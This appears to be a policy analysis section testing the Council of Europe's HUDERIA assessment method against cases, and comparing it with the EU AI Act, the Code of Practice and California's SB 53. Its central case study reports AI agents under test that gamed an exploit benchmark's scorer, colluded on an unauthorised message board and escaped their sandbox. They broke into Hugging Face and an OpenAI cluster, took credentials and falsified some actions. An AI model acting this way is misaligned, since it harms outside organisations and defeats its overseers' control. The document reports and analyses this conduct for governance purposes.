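A mid-sized company might adapt a powerful, freely available model and sell it as a general assistant. If its compliance team had no biologist, HUDERIA would not prompt it to find one. The Council's examples of relevant expertise include human rights, data protection, security and AI risks, but not biology or public health.

To save time, the team starts with list F and picks "information technology and networks". That entry suggests seven areas of concern, but not area 1. The entry for communication services also omits it. The entry for life sciences includes area 1, but the team would look there only if it already thought of its product as a tool for biology. The team answers the question about repurposing with a sensible paragraph about privacy, after reading the example given there of a face recognition system that checks people's identities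 and ends up being used to scan a concert for petty criminals.

Perhaps someone raises biological weapons anyway. A colleague points out that the company knows of no such incident and that a large trial found no significant benefit for beginners. The team records the impact as unlikely and reads that the process may end if impacts are unlikely. Acting in good faith and following the guidance, it moves on to the risk of biased answers, which customers have complained about.

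Leading developers would be less likely to make this mistake because they already employ specialists to look for biological risks. They could use HUDERIA to organise their specialists' findings, but they would not need it to discover the hazard. Companies without such specialists most need a reminder to look for it, and they would have to get that reminder from somewhere other than HUDERIA.

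## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents under test

A model can also do damage before its developer releases it, and without anyone asking it to. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack, and the model that carried out most of it had not been released.

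### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit security flaws. Each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access.

The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and two of its staff worked at OpenAI's offices for six days with a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.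 The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, but joined it anyway. A few refused, including one that called the intrusion "clearly unethical".

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible, and agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) concluded that they had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions. METR later found that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. METR's explanation seems more convincing, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. They had also found another way to produce the hidden data but expected the scorer to reject it. OpenAI's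 scorer did not check how an agent had obtained the data, so the attack did not improve their scores.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents also got into four accounts on other services and, by 19 July, had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

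METR's investigation covered only the dates OpenAI set, which excluded agents' earlier behaviour in training and most of the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. There was so much material that METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. But METR's counts of agents and messages come from records it could check in several ways, and they are consistent with OpenAI's account.

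### Missed warnings and the California lawsuit

The behaviour had started in May, when agents in training began leaving messages for each other and reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed signs of both in late May. In early July, heavy agent activity caused an outage, but the people who dealt with it did not know about the message board. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the board, and testing resumed. Agents had set up a new board by 8 July.

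OpenAI had also run the test without many of its usual safeguards, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. Developers have good reason to run such tests, since one that underestimates a model may release it with too little protection. But OpenAI had not switched on the system that monitors agents' written reasoning. It later concluded that the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

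California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the company tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up any resulting profits and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation, Xinhua reported.

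California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet decided the state's allegations, but OpenAI's own account of what its staff saw in May lends some support to the claim that the attack was foreseeable.

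The state claims, among other things, that OpenAI is a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights that a community shares. The claim covers the danger to the public as well as the losses of Hugging Face and its customers. It resembles what Smuha called societal harm, which HUDERIA can cover mainly under democracy and the rule of law, but a general danger to public safety fits neither heading well.

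### What an assessment before the test would have contained

If OpenAI had carried out a HUDERIA assessment just before it restarted testing in July, the scoping notes would have been short. The purpose was to measure hacking ability, the tests ran on isolated computers, and the only users were OpenAI's researchers. The list of affected people might have been empty, because there was no product and the agents were not supposed to reach anyone.

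HUDERIA covers tests in principle, because its third element assesses the impacts of "activities within the life cycle of an AI system", which include testing. But most of its questions are about the system's eventual release. List A's question about reach concerns a system that is "fully deployed as designed", and the Council of Europe adds that a trial on a limited group can reduce risk before a wider launch. List B treats a lack of evaluation as a risk factor. This is good advice for a welfare agency, but at OpenAI the evaluation created the danger.

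The assessor would then have considered whether the agents would operate close to decisions or actions that could affect people. They would not if the isolation worked, so the assessor could have concluded at triage that harm was unlikely and ended the process there.

An assessor who knew what had happened in May should have reached a different conclusion. Agents had already got onto the internet, so they might affect almost any organisation with a computer connected to it. Nobody could have consulted all those organisations, but the assessor could have considered where an agent might look for help with the test, and a popular platform for AI datasets would have been a reasonable guess.

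Even then, the assessor might have left the matter to OpenAI's security team. In list A, the Council of Europe notes that cybersecurity obligations remain subject to their own regulatory frameworks. List B's question about malicious actors does not prompt a team to consider that the system itself might attack someone.

### Autonomy and behaviour that is hard to predict

Four questions in the COBRA Resources come close to what happened.

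**B.6.2** covers systems that are hard to explain, predict or verify. It clearly applies to large language models, and it mentions behaviour that is "difficult to foresee or audit". It also includes a warning that the risks grow if no safeguards allow human intervention. An assessor who took that warning seriously would have asked why the monitoring was off. But the question is mainly about output that varies or that people cannot understand and challenge, especially when a system interacts with individuals. It would help a team notice that a chatbot gives two benefit claimants different answers, but it would be less likely to make them consider what an agent will do when its task is impossible.

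Question C.5.1, on autonomy, concerns interactions with affected people that humans do not fully control. The agents were highly autonomous by any standard, but they dealt mostly with computers and with each other. The question is also in list C, on deployment, which a team preparing an internal test might postpone. It does not mention groups of agents either. METR judged that the agents together reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, so an assessor who considered one agent at a time would have underestimated the danger. HUDERIA's question about systems operating "in tandem" could help, but it appears in the third element, which the team would not reach if it stopped at triage.

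**B.6.6, on human oversight and limits.** This is the closest match. It recommends "built-in operational constraints preventing the system from autonomously exceeding its intended scope", as well as human override, records that people can audit, and overseers with enough training and authority. OpenAI had problems with all of these:

- The agents got past the limits on where they could go.
- The monitoring that could have prompted someone to intervene was not running.
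- METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained actions that agents had falsified, although only in small experiments.
- The staff who saw the warning signs in May were not the ones who handled the outage in July.

B.6.6 applies only if a system informs or takes decisions that may affect human rights in ways that require human oversight. Its stated aim is fairness, and its explanation refers to decisions about people's rights or access to services, so a team testing hacking ability could easily consider it irrelevant. The question also focuses on whether limits exist, so a team could answer yes without testing whether they would hold against a capable agent trying to get around them.

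C.6.1 covers malfunction, misuse and malicious application. No person misused these agents, so an assessor would probably record the hazard as a malfunction, which is awkward because the agents' technical skills worked extremely well. The Council of Europe's examples are technical failure, use beyond the intended scope and deliberate misapplication. Use beyond the intended scope is fairly close, but "use" suggests that a person decided to do something new with the system.

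A team could record the hazard under any of these questions, but none of them describes it. A developer could also ask what harmful things the system might do in pursuit of its task that nobody asked it to do, and what would stop it. HUDERIA permits adding this question because its lists are open-ended.

### Sectors and areas of concern

OpenAI's agents did not really belong to any of the sectors in list F, but the natural choice would have been the private-sector entry for information technology and networks. That entry includes privacy and property, which cover reasonably well the private data the agents took. What the entry omits would matter more if similar agents broke into a hospital, an electoral commission or a power company.

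| Entry in list F | Suggested areas of concern | Some areas it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Information technology and networks (private) | Privacy, equality, expression, property, education, culture, children | Physical integrity, democracy, rule of law |
| Energy management (private) | Equality | Physical integrity, health, environment |
| Vehicle manufacturing and transport infrastructure (private) | Liberty and movement, equality, environment | Physical integrity, health |
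| Infrastructure development and maintenance (public) | Physical integrity, privacy, equality, thought and religion, property, health, children, environment | Democracy, rule of law |

The energy entry lists equality as the only suggested area of concern, although a long power cut in winter could kill people who depend on electric heating or medical equipment. The entry for public infrastructure, which also covers energy management, lists eight. An assessor could therefore start with one area of concern for a privately run electricity grid and eight for the same grid under public management, even though a failure would affect the same households.

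List F is only illustrative. The Council of Europe intends assessors to use it with the full descriptions of all 17 areas, but teams in a hurry will rely on the list most.

Filling in the missing areas would only partly solve the problem. An assessor naturally looks up the sector a system is meant to operate in, but an agent that escapes from a test can do harm in any sector whose computers it reaches. List B's question about critical infrastructure covers only AI that replaces an existing system there. Skipping list F and checking all 17 areas would be safer for agents with hacking skills.

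### Would the research exclusion apply?

The Framework Convention is not yet in force. Once it is, a similar test in a country that has ratified it might be exempt as research on a system not yet available for use.

OpenAI's research model would probably fall within the exclusion, because the company kept it internal and never planned to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to classify because it was already available to the public, but OpenAI was testing a version with fewer safeguards. If a state treated the two versions as the same system, the exclusion would not cover that part of the test. If it treated them as different systems, a developer could bring a released model back under the exclusion by removing its safeguards, which would be perverse.

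In hindsight, the ExploitGym test clearly fell under the exception for testing that may interfere with human rights, since agents obtained other people's private data. Before the test, a developer's view of whether such interference was possible would have depended on whether it trusted the isolation or took the events of May seriously. The exception is better read as covering any test of dangerous abilities in which a containment failure could harm outsiders. Otherwise, whether a test fell under the exception would depend on the developer's confidence in its own security.

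Someone has to assess a test in advance to find out whether the exception applies, but a developer who believes that the exclusion applies has no duty under the treaty to do so. A voluntary HUDERIA assessment could fill this gap.

California's new law on frontier AI did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

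### What a review could add

HUDERIA's iterative review would have been most useful before the attack. The Council of Europe lists security vulnerabilities and "significant events or occurrences leading to harmful or unintended consequences" among the changes that may call for a new assessment. The unauthorised internet access in May and the outage in July both qualify. A review before testing resumed could have brought together the team that had seen the message board and the people who were rebuilding the system. But HUDERIA's users decide which events trigger a review, so OpenAI could have followed the guidance and still treated the outage as a routine repair job.

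A review after the attack should change the estimated probability of such an event. An assessor can no longer dismiss it as unprecedented, because there is now a detailed record of agents escaping from a test and attacking another company. Other developers should also take the attack into account, particularly because OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon.

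Severity is harder to reassess. The damage was limited, and Hugging Face could cancel stolen credentials and repair its servers, so a reviewer who considered only what happened might rate the incident as minor. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", which is a better description. Because HUDERIA covers potential as well as actual impacts, a reviewer could consider what the same agents might have done if they had expected to find clues in a hospital's computers.

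The reviewer would also need to know why the agents behaved this way. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether the developer's remedies address the root causes. These questions would be a useful addition to HUDERIA, which gives no method for investigating a system's misconduct. METR could not answer them because they were outside the agreed scope of its investigation.

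OpenAI has offered a partial explanation. It found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training reinforced some of the cheating. It has since begun training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

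OpenAI would need a full list of earlier incidents, including those the public does not know about, to check at the next review whether these measures had worked. If California's figure of more than 80 is correct, OpenAI has much better evidence than any outsider for estimating how often its agents escape control.

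## The European Union's separate rules for systemic-risk models

The European Union's AI Act uses two separate duties to do what HUDERIA tries to do with one method. Some organisations that use AI will have to assess how a particular use affects people's fundamental rights. Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models already have to assess a different set of dangers, which the Act calls systemic risks. Both duties are legally binding, whereas HUDERIA is voluntary.

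### Assessing a particular use

Article 27 of the Act applies to certain *deployers* (organisations that use an AI system), mainly public bodies and companies that provide public services. Before they start using a system that the Act classes as high-risk, they must assess its effect on fundamental rights. They describe how they will use the system, which groups of people it may harm, how staff will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. They then send the results to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act's rules on AI systems.

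The Dutch tax authority would probably have had to do this for its childcare benefits model, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding whether to grant or reclaim public benefits. Many of the questions resemble HUDERIA's, but they concern rights rather than democracy or the rule of law as such. The tax authority could have recorded that parents were unable to challenge a secret score, since EU law protects the right to an effective remedy, but it would have had no obvious place to record parliament's failure to supervise it.

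Deployers do not yet have to comply with the high-risk rules, which a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The European Parliament adopted the amendments in June 2026. Raposo (2026) argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were more cosmetic than real and only gave the EU more time.

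The European Commission has used some of that time to draft a questionnaire for deployers, with help from the EU's fundamental rights agency. Its November 2026 announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, invites comments until 15 January 2027 and asks deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems.

### Which models count as a systemic risk

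Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the businesses and users that depend on the model.

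The Act's definition of systemic risk is broader in one way than the term *systemic hazard*, since it would cover an epidemic that killed millions even if every institution survived. But it is also narrower, because the risk must come from capabilities found only in the most advanced models. A president who used ordinary software to get around the courts would not create a systemic risk under the Act.

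The Act identifies these models partly by the amount of computation used to train them. Under *Article 51*, whose current text the European Commission reproduces, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would take about 116 days to perform that many. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on factors such as its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use.

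Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a company can calculate it before anyone knows what the model can do. The threshold also puts the duty on the original developer. The mid-sized company from the biological weapons case, which adapted a freely available model, would probably not count as the provider of a systemic-risk model unless it did extensive further training.

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the models and the computers that hold them from attack.

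### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Enforcement starts in 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), a notice for technology lawyers.

The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents, test models and order providers to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm WSGR. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The unit that evaluates models had only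 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler noted in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models had received extra questions about Article 55.

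The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer, the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

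*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act, like the Framework Convention, excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. That could exempt OpenAI's research model, but perhaps not GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

The Commission's mildest power is to request information. In an open letter that Uuk described, three nonprofits, joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, urged EU leaders to use the Commission's other powers if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and called on the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The AI Act therefore relies on self-assessment,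 as HUDERIA does, but under the Act a regulator can at least demand to see the evidence.

### The Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail on how a provider should assess systemic risk. Independent experts supplied this detail in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure described below.

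Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, overstates the benefit of signing when it describes signatories as enjoying a "presumption of conformity" with the Act.

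A provider begins by identifying risks. Four "specified" risks apply to every model that the chapter covers:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model helps to cause an attack or accident, for example by making it much easier for someone to build a weapon.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
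- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The provider must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include threats to privacy, equality, the environment and democratic processes, as well as concentration of power. The provider considers how each danger might arise and decides whether it meets the Act's definition of a systemic risk.

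The Code therefore gives less weight to risks to rights and society than to the four specified risks, which a provider cannot drop from its list. HUDERIA emphasizes rights and society more than those four risks.

The Code also lists possible sources of risk. Some describe the Hugging Face agents well, including disregard for the law, "colluding" with other AI systems, access to tools and poor infrastructure security. An assessor using this list before the test would have had more reason to ask what the agents might do together than one using HUDERIA's question about autonomy.

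Next, the provider writes scenarios describing how each risk could occur. For biological weapons, one scenario might involve a trained scientist who gets around the model's filters, and another might involve a thief who copies the model and removes its filters. The Code lets the provider decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them.

The provider then analyses each risk. It gathers research, forecasts and records of past incidents, and may interview experts or members of the public. It also tests the model, and some of these tests are open-ended because they might reveal unexpected behaviour. The Code suggests human uplift studies as one method, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is an example of such a study. The provider uses the results to trace the steps by which the model could cause harm and to estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be.

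The Code is no stricter than HUDERIA about the form of this estimate. A provider can use a range of percentages, a risk matrix or a word such as "moderate". But it must also have a rule for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and write that rule down at least two weeks before putting the model on the market.

For the four specified risks, this rule must include measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, and the provider must describe the safeguards that each tier would require. The provider must also leave a safety margin in case its tests underestimate the model or someone defeats the safeguards. For other systemic risks, such as damage to democratic processes, the provider can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

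Tiers based on capability make sense because nobody can measure the probability of a biological attack. A provider can test whether its model helps with a dangerous task, and it has to address the risk even if it considers an attack very unlikely. Under HUDERIA, a team that considers an attack very unlikely could stop at triage. But the provider chooses its own tiers, and the Code does not specify what level of risk is too high. A company could set a tier so high that no model would reach it for years. It would have to justify this choice to the AI Office, whose staff would need enough expertise to dispute it.

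In the last step, the provider decides whether to proceed. It may develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then repeat the assessment. The provider explains its reasoning in a report to the AI Office, normally by the day of release. The report must include the results of any tests by independent outside evaluators, or justify not using such evaluators.

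The provider must update this report after a serious incident or a near miss that undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. It must also update the report on its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions. HUDERIA's reviews have no such fixed triggers.

The Code requires lighter checks throughout development, including before a model's release. It also generally treats versions with and without safeguards as the same model. On that reading, the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI tested with fewer safeguards would fall under the Code, though the Code cannot extend the Act to models that the law does not cover.

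### California's definition of catastrophe

Unlike the EU's definition of systemic risk, the definition of catastrophic risk in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, includes numerical thresholds. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

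California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

A count of deaths is harder to dispute than HUDERIA's "seriousness". A team that thought its model might help kill 10,000 people could not call the harm moderate. But the definition does not cover an annulled election or a bloodless coup. It also excludes people's gradual loss of influence over government, because that does not happen in a single incident.

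The definition also works poorly for warnings, because a law meant to prevent catastrophes needs to collect information about accidents well below the catastrophic level. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. The Code gives a provider five days to report its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is hurt. OpenAI did notify the EU of the break-in under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

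### How HUDERIA compares

| | HUDERIA | AI Act, Article 27 | AI Act, Articles 51–55, and the Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the assessment | An AI system in its setting | A particular use of a high-risk system | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | A frontier model |
| Assessor | Whoever chooses to use it | Certain deployers | The provider, often with outside evaluators | The developer |
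| Harm | Damage to human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Damage to fundamental rights | Large-scale damage to health, safety, security, rights or society | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Trigger for action | The user's judgement | Plans to use the system, or a relevant change | Tiers set in advance, incidents and near misses | The developer's published thresholds, and certain incidents |
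| Legal force | None | Binding from December 2027 | The Act is binding; the Code is voluntary | Binding |

All four rely heavily on organisations to assess themselves, but they differ more in who receives the results. A HUDERIA user can keep them private, a deployer under Article 27 must send them to an authority, and a provider under the Code must report to the AI Office. The EU rules therefore give the assessor a forum in Bovens's sense.

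The two parts of the AI Act do not cover everything in HUDERIA. If a government gradually replaced its officials with AI agents built on a commercial model, a ministry might assess under Article 27 how the agents treated individual citizens. The model's provider might consider concentration of power in general, but it would know little about that government's plans. Both might miss the threat to the separation of powers, which HUDERIA covers under area 17.

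An accidental political slant in a chatbot could also fall outside the Code's definition of harmful manipulation, which refers to "strategic distortion" and so suggests intent. A provider could still record the slant as a risk to democratic processes, but would first have to decide that it was systemic, which HUDERIA does not require.

### Does HUDERIA need to cover catastrophe?

One could defend HUDERIA by pointing to the AI Act. If another tool deals with weapons and loss of control, it is reasonable for HUDERIA to concentrate on rights and institutions and not address mass death.

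The Council of Europe presents HUDERIA as guidance that people can combine with other frameworks, which is the basis for this argument. But HUDERIA does not assign catastrophic hazards to any of those frameworks. It lists the AI Act's risk management and fundamental rights impact assessment among the tools it should be compatible with, but not the Act's rules on systemic risk. The division of labour is therefore an interpretation of HUDERIA, and the Council has not adopted it as policy.

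The main objection is that a state without rules like the EU's may treat HUDERIA as sufficient. This is an inference from HUDERIA and the treaty, not a particular critic's position. To meet its duties under the Framework Convention, a ministry could send its staff on a HUDERIA course, assess a general-purpose model and believe that it had finished. The triage step includes no instruction to look for a second tool.

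Such a state might still benefit from the EU's rules. Developers often sell the same model in many countries, so a safeguard that satisfies the AI Office may also protect people in Albania. But a developer can offer a different version outside the EU or stay out of the EU market. The AI Office must also keep providers' information confidential, so an Albanian regulator might see only a public summary.

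A small country would gain little from trying to repeat a frontier developer's work, because it would not have the unreleased versions of the model, the test results or enough specialists to interpret them. It therefore makes sense to leave the technical assessment of biological weapons risks to the developer and a well-equipped regulator, provided that both are doing it.

HUDERIA's triage step could direct anyone assessing a product built on a general-purpose model to ask for the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks. If there is none, they should not treat low probability as a reason to stop the assessment. CDNET could include this advice in its planned report on compatibility with other frameworks.
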